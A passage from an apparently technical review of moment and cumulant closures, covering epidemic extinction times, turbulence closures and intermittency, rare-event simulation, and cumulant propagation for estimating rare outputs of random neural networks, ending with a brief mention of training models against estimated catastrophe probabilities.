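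They also point out that an earlier numerical check, which seemed to confirm the diffusion method, used only cases near the threshold. A better choice of drift and noise can't fix the method. They show that a diffusion equation adjusted to give the right exponent still can't give both the right quasi-stationary distribution and the right extinction time.

According to Ovaskainen and Meerson, ecologists' influential formulas for how long a species will survive also come from the diffusion approximation, so they are correct only for slowly growing populations. The formulas in effect extrapolate from typical fluctuations to the much larger one that wipes out the population. Field researchers do something similar when they judge a population's risk of extinction from the size of its ordinary fluctuations.

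### Why keeping more terms does not fix it

Trying to correct the diffusion approximation by keeping a third or fourth term of the Kramers–Moyal expansion produces an equation that doesn't describe any random process, and its solutions can include negative probabilities. Robert Pawula proved in 1967 that the expansion either stops by the second term or never stops. If any even moment of the jumps above the second is zero, there are no jumps of finite size, so all the moments above the second are zero. Pawula's result resembles Marcinkiewicz's theorem that a distribution with finitely many nonzero cumulants has none above the second.

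In the SIS model with N = 100 and R₀ = 2, keeping two terms gives an exponent of 18.9 and keeping three gives 19.8. The true value is 19.3, so the third term makes the estimate no more accurate. The problem is more severe with R₀ = 5. Solutions of the three-term equation then oscillate and change sign once fewer than about 17 people are infected, so the equation gives no usable estimate of the probability of extinction.

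Adding cumulants to the Gaussian fails in a different way. Suppose someone knows the leading large-N value of every cumulant of n and adds them one at a time to the exponent, as in Cramér's series. The exponent becomes

(N/R₀)[(R₀ − 1)²/2 − (R₀ − 1)³/6 + (R₀ − 1)⁴/12 − …].

For N = 100 and R₀ = 2, stopping after two, three, four and five cumulants gives exponents of 25, 16.7, 20.8 and 18.3, which slowly approach 19.3. For R₀ = 5, the first three exponents are 160, −53 and 373. The second would mean a probability of e⁵³, which is impossible because it is greater than 1. The series converges only for R₀ up to 2, so for more infectious diseases, using any finite number of cumulants in this way does not help, even if they are known exactly.

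The closed equations can also fail at high orders. Martins and colleagues set successively higher cumulants to zero in the SIS model with N = 100. For R₀ = 1.6, each added moment up to the fifth made the mean more accurate, but beyond the fifth the stable endemic state disappeared. They observed that the R₀ needed for a stable endemic state keeps rising with the order of the closure, apparently without limit.

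They also found that as the order of the equations increases, zero infected is a stable state over a wider range of R₀. But the disease survives for an enormously long time, and equations that have lost the endemic state can't describe that period. The stable zero state therefore doesn't mean that the closure describes extinction correctly.

### Keeping the whole exponential

The WKB approximation, named after the physicists Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin, expands the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself. It starts by writing the quasi-stationary distribution as

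π(n) ≈ exp[−N S(n/N)],

where S is a smooth function to be found. Let p be the slope of S. Moving down by one person multiplies π by about eᵖ, and moving up by one multiplies it by about e⁻ᵖ. Substituting these factors into the balance of probability flows gives

λ(eᵖ − 1) + μ(e⁻ᵖ − 1) = 0.

One solution is p = 0, which corresponds to the equation without randomness. The other is p = ln(μ/λ) = −ln ρ, and integrating it gives the correct extinction exponent. The diffusion approximation amounts to replacing eᵖ with 1 + p + p²/2 in this equation. This is accurate when p is small, but p is about −1.6 near extinction with R₀ = 5. The full exponential includes all the moments of the jumps.

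The calculation also gives the most likely way for the disease to die out. In these one-step models, the number of cases follows the normal growth curve of an outbreak in reverse, falling from the endemic level to a handful.

Assaf and Meerson found that the WKB formula agreed very well with simulations of their animal population at R₀ = 2. They note that the diffusion approximation usually gives extinction times with an error that grows exponentially with population size. The WKB approximation fails when only a few individuals are left, because n can no longer be treated as continuous. Crowding hardly matters at that point, so researchers can use a simpler exact solution there. With several interacting populations, there is usually no formula for S, and researchers have to find the most likely path numerically.

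All of this requires the infection and recovery rates at every n, including values the disease almost never reaches. The comparison between the infection and the animal population shows that the mean and variance near the endemic level aren't enough to determine these rates.

The WKB answer also depends on the model's assumptions that individuals' bad luck is independent and that conditions never change. Under those assumptions large populations practically never die out, but real ones do. Ovaskainen and Meerson review models in which the environment also varies, so that a bad year affects everyone at once. When this variation is strong, the extinction time grows only as a power of the population size if bad spells are brief, and hardly depends on population size if they last long enough. The estimate of 10³⁴ infectious periods therefore applies to the SIS model and may be far too long for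 an actual population.

### Closures that allow for extinction

Some closures do include extinction. In *Novel Moment Closure Approximations in Stochastic Epidemics*, Krishnarajah, Cook and colleagues (2003) first kept two moments and tried distributions with more suitable shapes. One was the beta-binomial, which describes a whole number between 0 and the population size N and can be strongly skewed. For a fungal disease without recovery, spreading among 50 radish seedlings, a beta-binomial closure matched the simulated distributions much better than the normal and lognormal closures did.

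The beta-binomial closure has a flexible shape, but it still failed to predict extinction in some cases of the SIS model. In a population of 20, it correctly predicted that the disease would die out when R₀ = 1.2. When R₀ was 2 or 6, both it and the lognormal closure predicted that the disease would last forever. For R₀ = 2, this is badly wrong even over short times, because the exact average extinction time from the endemic level is only 68 infectious periods.

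Krishnarajah and colleagues therefore gave extinction its own parameter. Their mixture closures assume that n is 0 with probability z and otherwise follows a lognormal or beta-binomial distribution. Three moments determine z and the two parameters of the other distribution, and the mixture then gives the fourth moment, which closes the equations.

These closures predict extinction at all three values of R₀, but too early. The next table gives the average extinction time, in infectious periods, for N = 20. The mixture rows come from solving their closed equations for the long-run decay rate of the surviving fraction.

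| | R₀ = 2 | R₀ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, from the endemic level | 68 | 29 million |
| Lognormal mixture | 17 | 70 |
| Beta-binomial mixture | 34 | 1,000 |

The beta-binomial mixture is wrong by a factor of two at R₀ = 2, which may be good enough for some purposes, but by a factor of almost 30,000 at R₀ = 6, where extinction is rare.

The mixtures do better on the relation between the probability of extinction and the average number infected. Krishnarajah and colleagues found that they reproduced much of it, with a good match for R₀ = 6 once the probability of extinction exceeded 5%. This relation is easier to get right because the average is roughly the fraction of epidemics that survive times the endemic level, however quickly that fraction falls.

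The timing is harder because z should grow at a rate equal to the probability that exactly one person is infected. In the mixture closures, the extinction rate is instead whatever value makes the three moment equations consistent with one another. For R₀ = 6 the true rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so even a slight error in the assumed fourth moment produces an extinction rate far larger than the true one.

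## Closures in turbulence and the statistics of extreme bursts

The closures for molecules and infections track one or two changing counts, whereas a moving fluid has a velocity at every point. Physicists have been trying to close the fluid's moment equations since the 1940s. They eventually found a closure that gives sensible values for the average energy of eddies of each size, but it gives almost no information about the rare, violent bursts that turbulent flows produce.

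### Why the equations never close

The Navier–Stokes equations give the rate of change of the velocity u of a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t = −(u·∇)u − ∇p/ρ + ν∇²u.

Here p is the pressure, ρ the density and ν the viscosity, or internal friction. The velocity u appears twice in the first term on the right because the fluid carries its own velocity along with it. In a fluid that can't be compressed, the pressure also depends on products of two velocities. The equation for the average velocity E[u] therefore contains averages of the form E[uu], the equation for E[uu] contains E[uuu], and so on. Zambrano and Duraisamy (2025) write out the second- and third-order equations in full in *Two-point Turbulence Closures in Physical Space*, and each depends on moments of the next order.

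The second-order moments determine the energy spectrum, which is the average kinetic energy in eddies of each size. The spectrum can't be negative, because it is an average of squares. The third-order moments determine how fast energy moves between eddies of different sizes. In three dimensions, energy mostly moves from large eddies to small ones, where viscosity turns it into heat.

### A closure that produced negative energy

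Setting the third cumulants to zero, as the normal closure does, would stop this transfer of energy altogether. In 1941 Mikhail Millionshchikov proposed keeping the third-order moments and setting the fourth cumulants to zero instead. If u₁ to u₄ are velocity components at four points and average zero, this gives

E[u₁u₂u₃u₄] = E[u₁u₂]E[u₃u₄] + E[u₁u₃]E[u₂u₄] + E[u₁u₄]E[u₂u₃],

which is exact for Gaussian velocities. The third-order equation then contains only second- and third-order moments, so the chain ends. This is the quasi-normal closure.

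Testing this closure took two decades, because the resulting equations have to be solved by computer. Ogura (1963), in *A consequence of the zero-fourth-cumulant approximation in the decay of isotropic turbulence*, solved them for turbulence that dies away without being stirred. He varied the Taylor-scale Reynolds number R_λ, which measures how strongly the fluid's own motion outweighs viscosity. At R_λ = 28.8 and 14.4, the energy of some eddies became negative. At 7.2 and 1.8 it stayed positive, but viscosity largely controlled the decay, so the closure had little effect. Turbulence in modern simulations has an R_λ in the hundreds or thousands.

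The closure fails because it lets the third-order moments grow too large. A toy model with two variables shows how. Let e be the energy in a group of large eddies, and let f be the rate at which it leaves them, which stands in for the third-order moments. A product of second-order moments drives f, so take

de/dt = −f, df/dt = e²,

with e = 1 and f = 0 at the start. The energy reaches zero at t = 1.72. By then f has built up to 0.82 and nothing reduces it, so energy keeps leaving eddies that have none left. In the real closure viscosity does reduce the third-order moments, but only weakly at high Reynolds numbers.

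### Orszag's repair

In a real fluid the third-order moments stop growing because eddies continually distort one another and break up the correlations between them. The fourth cumulants describe this effect, but the quasi-normal closure removes them. In 1970 Steven Orszag added a substitute for their contribution. *Turbulence and turbulent pattern formation in a minimal model for active fluids* (2017) gives this substitute as −μ times the third-order moment, where μ is a sum of damping rates for the three eddy sizes involved. In the toy model, the second equation becomes df/dt = e² − μf, and e stays positive only if the damping is strong enough.

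A further step in Orszag's closure removes the remaining risk by calculating the third-order moments from the present energy spectrum instead of its whole history. In the toy model this sets f to e²/μ, the value at which growth and damping balance. The energy is then 1/(1 + t/μ), which never reaches zero. In the full closure, eddies of each size lose energy at a rate proportional to the energy they have, and their gains are never negative, so a spectrum that starts positive stays positive.

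The result is the eddy-damped quasi-normal Markovian closure, or EDQNM ("Markovian" means that only the present state matters). It takes little compute and is widely used, but neither the damping nor the Markovian step follows from the Navier–Stokes equations. Zambrano and Duraisamy note that the Markovian step lacks a fundamental justification. The strength of the damping is adjustable. Frederiksen, Kitsios and O'Kane (2024) write in *Statistical Dynamics and Subgrid Modelling of Turbulence* that its form was chosen to match the known spectrum of turbulence, in which energy falls as the −5/3 power of the wavenumber (the inverse of eddy size). The closure therefore agrees with that spectrum partly by construction.

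The repair can also fail when turbulence interacts with waves, such as large-scale Rossby waves in the atmosphere. The closure multiplies its energy transfers by a relaxation time, which has to be positive. Frederiksen and colleagues explain that changing waves can make the relaxation time negative, and describe newer closures that avoid this problem.

### What a correct spectrum leaves out

EDQNM restores realisability, meaning that some random velocity field has the spectrum it computes. But many different fields share any given spectrum, and one of them is Gaussian, with hardly any extreme bursts. The spectra from Robert Kraichnan's 1959 direct interaction approximation are also always realisable because, as Frederiksen and colleagues explain, they are the exact spectra of a certain random model. That model isn't the fluid, so its existence is no evidence that the approximation gets the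 fluid's rare events right.

Real turbulence is intermittent, meaning that its most intense motion is concentrated in small regions and short bursts, and this concentration increases at smaller scales. The review *Cascades and transitions in turbulent flows* (2018) points out that EDQNM cannot produce intermittency because it assumes nearly Gaussian statistics.

Physicists measure intermittency with structure functions. Take two points a distance r apart, and let δu be the difference between their velocities along the line joining them. The structure function of order p is the moment

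Sₚ(r) = E[(δu)ᵖ].

For distances r well below the size of the largest eddies and well above the scale at which viscosity dominates, Sₚ(r) is roughly proportional to r raised to a power ζₚ, called the scaling exponent.

Andrey Kolmogorov predicted these exponents in 1941. He assumed that velocity differences at such distances depend only on r and on ε, the average rate at which energy passes down to smaller eddies. The only combination of the two with the units of velocity is (εr)^(1/3), so Sₚ(r) must be proportional to r^(p/3). Under this theory, the distribution of velocity differences has the same shape at every distance, apart from its width.

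In 1994 Zhen-Su She and Emmanuel Lévêque proposed a formula that allows for intermittency:

ζₚ = p/9 + 2[1 − (2/3)^(p/3)].

| Order p | Kolmogorov | She–Leveque |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 2.94 |

The theories agree at order 3, where Kolmogorov derived the exponent exactly from the equations of motion. At order 2, which determines the energy spectrum, their exponents differ by only 0.03, so a researcher who checked only the spectrum could easily miss the disagreement. At order 12, where rare, large velocity differences dominate the average, the exponents differ by more than 1.

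### How far the high orders depart

Recent data support intermittency but depart from the She–Leveque formula too. *Scaling exponents saturate in three-dimensional isotropic turbulence* (Iyer, Sreenivasan and Yeung, 2020) reports a second-order exponent of 0.72 in simulations with R_λ up to 1,300. The exponents for transverse differences, which use the velocity at right angles to the line between the points, stopped rising with order at about 2. *Saturation and multifractality of Lagrangian and Eulerian scaling exponents* (Buaria and Sreenivasan, 2023) confirms this, with a value of about 2.1 from order 10 onwards.

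The exponents for differences along the line may also level off. In *Experimental Evidence for Longitudinal Scaling Exponent Saturation in Shear Turbulence*, Gupta and Bewley (2026) measured the velocity in a wind tunnel 40,000 times a second for ten days. At R_λ ≈ 1,400 the exponents levelled off near 2.2 from about order 12, but at R_λ ≈ 400 they kept rising.

The disagreement is easier to see in the moments themselves. In Gupta and Bewley's experiment, power-law behaviour holds over a 25-fold range of distances. Dividing the twelfth moment by the sixth power of the second gives a ratio that depends only on the distribution's shape. From the largest of these distances to the smallest, Kolmogorov's theory predicts no change in this ratio, the She–Leveque formula predicts a 54-fold increase, and the measured exponents imply a 350-fold increase. For the fourth moment divided by the square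 of the second, the She–Leveque formula predicts only a 1.4-fold increase.

The levelling off of the exponents has a simple geometric interpretation. The chance that a random point lies within a distance r of a thin line is proportional to r². If the largest velocity jumps occur across thin vortex filaments, the chance of seeing such a jump therefore falls roughly as r², whatever its size, and all the high moments share an exponent of about 2. Gupta and Bewley found direct support for this in the tails of the velocity-jump distributions. After they rescaled the probabilities by r^2.2, the tails at different distances typically agreed to within a factor of two for jumps larger than 3.5 times the typical velocity fluctuation.

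It's unclear whether this holds for turbulence in general. The upper and lower halves of their flow moved at very different speeds, which may intensify bursts. Iyer and colleagues saw no levelling off along the line in simulations without such a difference, although their data at the highest Reynolds number stopped at order 10. A theory that Buaria and Sreenivasan cite predicts levelling off at 7.3, but only beyond order 30. So even with trillions of data points, researchers can't yet extrapolate reliably from moderate orders to very high ones.

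### Extreme gradients and dissipation

Velocity gradients, which measure how sharply the velocity changes from point to point, also show intermittency. *Universality of extreme events in turbulent flows* (Buaria and Pumir, 2024) reports the standardised moments of these gradients from simulations. The fourth moment, called the flatness, is the excess kurtosis plus 3.

| R_λ | Flatness (order 4) | Order 6 |
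|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, for comparison | 3 | 15 |
| 140 | 5.74 | 113 |
| 390 | 8.02 | 354 |
| 650 | 9.90 | 609 |
| 1,300 | 13.1 | 1,495 |

In units set by the viscosity and the average dissipation (the rate at which viscosity turns motion into heat), the second moment is 1/15 in every simulation. Someone who tracked only that moment would miss the 13-fold growth of the sixth moment between R_λ = 140 and 1,300. Buaria and Pumir found the same growth rates in simulated channel flow, and their measurements from a mixing tank fitted the same pattern. The Gaussian approximation therefore gets worse as turbulence gets stronger, and in much the same way in different flows.

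*Extreme velocity gradients in turbulent flows* (Buaria, Pumir and colleagues, 2019) compared the full distributions of dissipation in simulations with R_λ from 140 to 650. The distributions nearly coincided up to about seven times the average dissipation, but beyond that the tails grew wider as R_λ increased. The strongest gradients, relative to typical ones, grew as R_λ to the power 0.775, or by a factor of 3.3 over this range.

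The tails of the simulated dissipation distribution were fitted with a stretched exponential, exp(−bxᶜ), where x is the dissipation divided by its average and c is about 0.25. In a Gaussian velocity field, c would be 1, so the tail would fall far faster. The fit started at x = 50, where the simulations still had enough data to measure the probabilities. In a Gaussian field with the same energy spectrum, the chance that the dissipation at a given point exceeds 50 times its average is below 10⁻⁵¹. That field would still have exactly the right average dissipation, because the spectrum and the viscosity determine it.

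Such extremes are hard to measure even in a simulation that solves the full equations. Buaria and colleagues halved the usual time step because earlier work had shown that longer steps exaggerated the largest gradients. *Finding a reconnection in a vortex-haystack* (2026) reports laboratory measurements of a related quantity, the rate at which energy passes to scales too small to resolve. In some events, this rate was thousands of times its average. The ten strongest events in one set of runs lasted on average only about three times as long as the smallest eddies take to turn over.

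### Steering simulations towards rare events

More computing power alone won't capture the rarest events. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *The new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations* (2026) describes the first simulations with more than 35 trillion grid points, which reached R_λ ≈ 2,500. At that resolution, following the largest eddies through ten turnovers would take two years or more of almost continuous computing, so the team averaged over a few short runs. Averaging over short runs works for small, brief bursts, but not for a change in the whole flow pattern that happens once in thousands of turnovers.

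Jupiter's atmosphere may offer an example. Its coloured bands follow jets of wind that normally persist for centuries, but around 1940 the planet lost one of these jets. In *A rare event algorithm links transitions in turbulent flows with activated nucleations* (2018), Bouchet, Rolland and Simonnet studied such changes in a simplified model of a rotating atmosphere. With suitable settings, the model can have either two or three pairs of alternating jets, and random forcing occasionally switches it between the two states. A direct simulation of about a million turnovers produced only ten switches.

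They used adaptive multilevel splitting, a method that copies the most promising simulations. To study switches from two jets to three, it works as follows:

1. Run N simulations from the two-jet state, and score each by how close it came to three jets.
2. Delete the one with the lowest score. Copy another simulation up to the moment when it passed that score, and continue the copy with new random forcing.
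3. Repeat until all the simulations reach the three-jet state. Each replacement multiplies the estimated probability by 1 − 1/N.

For example, with 1,000 simulations and 20,000 replacements, the estimated probability is 0.999^20,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The copying makes the rare event common in the sample, and the formula corrects for this oversampling.

Lower friction in the model makes switches rarer. The table compares the time needed to collect 1,000 of them on 200 processors.

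| Friction | With splitting | Direct simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 1.0 day | 15 days |
| 0.0009 | 1.4 days | 210 days |
| 0.0006 | 2.2 days | about 51 years |
| 0.00045 | 3.4 days | about 2,050 years |

From the first row to the last, the computation needed rises 50,000-fold for direct simulation but only 3.4-fold for splitting. Nobody can check the last row by direct simulation, but splitting had already passed a test on a simpler equation with a known answer, where it correctly calculated average waiting times about 10¹⁵ times longer than a typical direct simulation. The atmosphere model is too simple for its switching rates to apply to Jupiter.

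The switches also resembled one another. A new jet always formed at the edge of a westward jet, and 80% of the switches from two jets to three stayed within a narrow tube around a typical path. This matches the theoretical prediction that, when random forcing is weak, almost all occurrences of a rare event follow nearly the same route, called an instanton.

Instantons can also be computed directly, by searching for the most likely forcing that produces the event. This is the fluid version of the saddlepoint method that cosmologists use to find the most likely history behind a large fluctuation. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking for Extreme Vorticity and Strain* (2021) applies it to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations to find the most likely way for the fluid to be stretched very strongly at one point. For large enough stretching, lopsided flows are more likely than flows that look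 the same from every side of the stretching axis, so a calculation that assumed symmetry would underestimate the tail. The instanton alone gives only the exponential part of the probability. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023) shows that the factor multiplying this part, which accounts for small variations around the most likely route, is also feasible to compute for this problem.

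## Cumulant propagation through random neural networks

A neural network transforms its input layer by layer, much as a fluid or an epidemic changes over time. If the inputs are random, so are the activations in every layer, and a few cumulants can approximate each layer's distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes cumulant propagation, a method that calculates these cumulants one layer at a time without running any inputs through the network. The method outperforms sampling in wide, shallow, untrained networks, and its advantage is largest for rare events.

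### A network with fixed weights

The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with L hidden layers of n neurons each, where n is the width. Each layer multiplies its input by an n × n matrix of weights, W, and each hidden layer then applies an activation function f to every entry of the result. The usual choice is ReLU, f(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training. The n inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

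The task is to find the average output of one such network over random inputs, with its weights fixed. Averaging over the weights as well would give zero for every output, because each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. For a particular network the average usually isn't zero, and the algorithm has to compute it from that network's weights. Wu and colleagues average over many networks only afterwards, to measure the algorithm's typical error.

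### Carrying cumulants through a layer

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* traces the method to an appendix of *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu applied it to circuits built from additions and multiplications. Special cases for neural networks are older. According to Wu and colleagues, Frey and Hinton had formulas for the mean and variance of a neuron's output by 1999.

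Multiplying by the weight matrix W is the easy step. If the numbers entering a layer have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the results have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Cumulants of order r transform in the same way, with r copies of W. These formulas are exact for any distribution, and each output cumulant depends only on input cumulants of the same order.

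The activation function does mix them, because it is nonlinear. To handle it, the algorithm writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, the same ones that appear in the Edgeworth expansion. For a standard Gaussian input z, the expansion of ReLU begins

max(z, 0) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.0166(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + ….

Every Hermite polynomial after the constant averages to zero, so the constant, 0.399, is the neuron's average output. In general, the coefficient of Heₖ(z) is hₖ/k!, where hₖ is the average of f(z)Heₖ(z). If a neuron's input has a different mean and variance, the algorithm expands around the Gaussian with that mean and variance.

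When the input isn't exactly Gaussian, the polynomials no longer average to zero. For an input Z with mean 0 and variance 1, the averages of He₃(Z) and He₄(Z) are the cumulants κ₃ and κ₄, so

E[f(Z)] = h₀ + h₃κ₃/6 + h₄κ₄/24 + ….

This is the Gram–Charlier series, applied to an average instead of a density. There is a similar series for the covariance between two neurons' outputs. If their inputs are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and covariance c, it is

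Cov[f(Z₁), f(Z₂)] = h₁²c + h₂²c²/2 + h₃²c³/6 + …,

which for ReLU is 0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …. Wu and colleagues derive a general formula that gives output cumulants of any order as a sum of products of Hermite coefficients and input cumulants. The sum is infinite for most activation functions, so the algorithm keeps only the largest terms, and it tracks cumulants only up to a chosen order K.

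Cumulant propagation is a deduction–projection estimator, which keeps a compressed description of a system and alternates between two operations. Deduction works out exactly how the next step of the computation changes the description. Projection then compresses the result back into the allowed form, here a list of low-order cumulants. The moment closures that Bronstein and Koeppl describe as repeated fits work the same way. According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), the advantage of this framing is that it shows that the error comes from the projection.

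### Covariance propagation, step by step

With K = 2, the algorithm tracks only means and covariances and treats the inputs to each activation function as Gaussian. It works as follows:

1. Start with μ = 0 and Σ equal to the identity matrix, which are the exact values for the inputs.
2. Replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ, using the next layer's weights. At the output layer, stop and return μ.
3. For each neuron i, let Y be a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance Σᵢᵢ. Calculate aᵢ = E[f(Y)], bᵢ = E[f(Y)²] and cᵢ, the average slope of f at Y.
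4. Replace μᵢ with aᵢ, Σᵢᵢ with bᵢ − aᵢ², and each off-diagonal Σᵢⱼ with cᵢcⱼΣᵢⱼ. Return to step 2.

ReLU has simple formulas for all three averages. Leaving out the subscripts and writing σ² for the variance, they are

a = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

b = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ),

c = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ and φ are again the standard Gaussian's cumulative probability and density.

In the first hidden layer of a wide network, each neuron's input has mean 0 and variance close to 2. The formulas give a = 0.56, b = 1 and c = 0.5, so each neuron's output has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. A neuron in the second layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, so its average input is 0.56 times the sum of those weights. This average is typically about 0.8 in size, and its sign depends on the weights.

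### Power cumulants and the extra trace

Step 4 calculates a neuron's variance exactly but uses only the first term of the series for the covariance between two neurons. This is safe because different neurons have different random weights, so the covariance of their inputs is typically about 1/√n of their variance. For ReLU at width 256, with c = 1/16, the first term gives 0.0156 and the full series gives 0.0159.

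A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so c = 1. The first term alone then gives 0.25, which is 27% below the full series' sum of 0.341. This error would be just as large in a wider network.

Power cumulants avoid this. Whenever a neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, the algorithm rewrites the cumulant in terms of powers of that neuron's output and expands those powers directly. For example, the third cumulant of X, X and Y equals Cov[X², Y] − 2E[X]Cov[X, Y]. The variance becomes E[f(Y)²] − E[f(Y)]², as in step 4.

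Another correction is necessary when K is odd. Suppose K = 3, and consider a neuron that receives the sum of wⱼXⱼ over the n neurons below it. If the Xⱼ were independent, the third cumulant of this sum would be the sum of wⱼ³κ₃(Xⱼ), and the fourth would be the sum of wⱼ⁴κ₄(Xⱼ). Each weight is about 1/√n in size, so the third-order terms are about n^(−3/2) each. Because the weights have random signs, these terms mostly cancel, and their sum is about √n · n^(−3/2) = 1/n in size. The fourth-order terms are only about n⁻² each, but the fourth powers of the weights are never negative, so the terms add up to about n · n⁻² = 1/n as well.

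An algorithm that kept the third cumulants and dropped the fourth would therefore omit a contribution as large as the one it kept. Tracking all the fourth cumulants would take a lot of computation, but the part that adds up is nearly the same for every neuron in a layer, so the algorithm can represent it with a single number, the trace, which is the sum of κ[Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ] over all i and j. With K = 1, the corresponding number is the sum of the variances. When Wu and colleagues removed both corrections, the algorithm's error stopped falling with width and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

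### Why truncation works in wide networks

The same reasoning gives about 1/n² for the fifth and sixth cumulants, and smaller values for higher orders. Wu and colleagues prove, for polynomial activation functions, that the cumulants shrink with width even though the neurons in a layer aren't independent. Chemical closures have no such guarantee. At width 256, if we treat the first layer's outputs as independent, the second layer's inputs have a typical skewness of about 0.025 and an excess kurtosis of about 0.03. By comparison, the sum of ten waiting times, for which the Edgeworth expansion failed badly, has a skewness of 0.63 and an excess kurtosis of 0.6.

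For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error of the estimated average is of order 1/nᴷ, so raising K by one divides the error by about n. It also multiplies the number of operations by about n, since the basic algorithm needs about nᴷ⁺¹. For K of 3 or more, a factorised version stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly and needs only about nᴷ operations.

For a mean squared error of about 1/n³, sampling needs about n³ runs of n² operations each, or n⁵ in total, while the factorised algorithm with K = 3 needs about n³. This n² speedup is a favourable case, because K must be a whole number. For an error slightly below 1/n³, the algorithm may need K = 4 and about n⁴ operations, while sampling still needs only about n⁵, so the theorem guarantees only a factor-of-n speedup. It covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and error targets of order 1/n² or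 smaller that shrink no faster than some power of 1/n.

ReLU isn't a polynomial, so Wu and colleagues tested the ReLU case experimentally. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling at K = 4. In narrow networks, raising K could make the estimate worse. The algorithm also often loses to sampling in running time, because its code is not optimised.

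The error grows with depth because each layer makes the activations a little less Gaussian, and these departures accumulate. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, which roughly matches their experiments. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the error by eight, whereas sampling error, relative to the output's variance, doesn't depend on depth.

These results concern the absolute error of an average, so they give no useful guarantee for rare events. With K = 3, four hidden layers and width 256, (L/n)ᴷ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Its square root, about 0.002, is the typical error in standard deviations of the output, up to a constant factor. An error of that size would make an estimate of a one-in-a-million probability meaningless.

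### The rare-event test

Wu and colleagues tested rare events separately. They took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function, which returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. A neuron's average output is therefore the probability that its input exceeds 3. In a very wide network of this depth, the inputs to the threshold have a standard deviation of about 0.9, and their averages vary by about 1.1 from neuron to neuron, so the probability of exceeding 3 differs greatly between neurons.

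The tests compared the factorised algorithm with K = 3 against sampling with N = 5,695 runs, which takes a similar number of operations. They used 205 random seeds, divided by true probability into seven groups, each spanning a factor of ten. Within a group, the relative error was the root mean squared error divided by the root mean squared probability, so an estimator that always returns zero has a relative error of exactly 100%.

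The relative error of sampling reaches 100% when the probability is 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, and below that sampling does worse than answering zero. At probabilities 100 times lower, the relative error of cumulant propagation was still under 30%. Sampling would need about six million runs, or 1,100 times as much computation, to match that. Cumulant propagation continued to beat every alternative down to a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. At lower probabilities, no method did significantly better than answering zero.

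The table ranks the methods for probabilities below 1/N, from best to worst, before they all become useless.

| Method | How it estimates the probability |
|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation | Calculates cumulants from the weights, then expands the threshold function in Hermite polynomials |
| Cumulant extrapolation | Estimates the mean, variance and third cumulant from samples, then uses the same expansion |
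| Gaussian extrapolation | Estimates the mean and variance from samples, then takes a Gaussian tail |
| Zero | Always answers zero |
| Plain sampling | Counts how many runs exceed the threshold |

Cumulant extrapolation beat Gaussian extrapolation, which shows that including the third cumulant helps. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights instead of estimating them from samples made little difference to the Gaussian method, so its error comes mostly from ignoring the higher cumulants. Cumulant propagation beat cumulant extrapolation, so calculating the cumulants from the weights worked better than estimating them from samples.

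A rough calculation shows why the sampled version does poorly. The Hermite expansion of a threshold function gives the Gram–Charlier tail formula, which adds φ(t)(t² − 1)g/6 to the Gaussian tail probability, where t is the threshold in standard deviations above the mean and g is the skewness. (With K = 3, the algorithm also includes a fourth-order term from the trace.) A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by 4.6 standard deviations with probability about 1/(100N), and at that threshold the skewness correction is about 16g times the Gaussian tail probability. A skewness estimated from 5,695 samples is typically off by about √(6/5,695), or 0.03. This error alone changes the estimated probability by about half of its Gaussian value.

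The size of the correction also shows how much the method depends on width. A skewness of 0.03 raises the tail probability by half, which a polynomial correction can represent fairly well. At the waiting times' skewness of 0.63, the same correction would be ten times the Gaussian tail. At −0.07, the corrected probability would be negative unless the fourth-order term offset the skewness term.

Cramér's range for K = 3 is n^(1/4) standard deviations, which is 4 for n = 256. The algorithm was still fairly accurate at a probability equivalent to 4.6 Gaussian standard deviations and stopped being useful at about 5.5. This rough agreement is only suggestive, because Cramér's result is for independent terms, leaves out a constant factor, and keeps the cumulants in an exponent instead of a polynomial.

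### Training against the estimate

The estimate depends smoothly on the weights, so a developer could adjust the weights to reduce it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the long-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This could, in principle, reduce the probability of a failure nobody has seen, whereas ordinary training gets no signal from a catastrophe that never appears in its samples.

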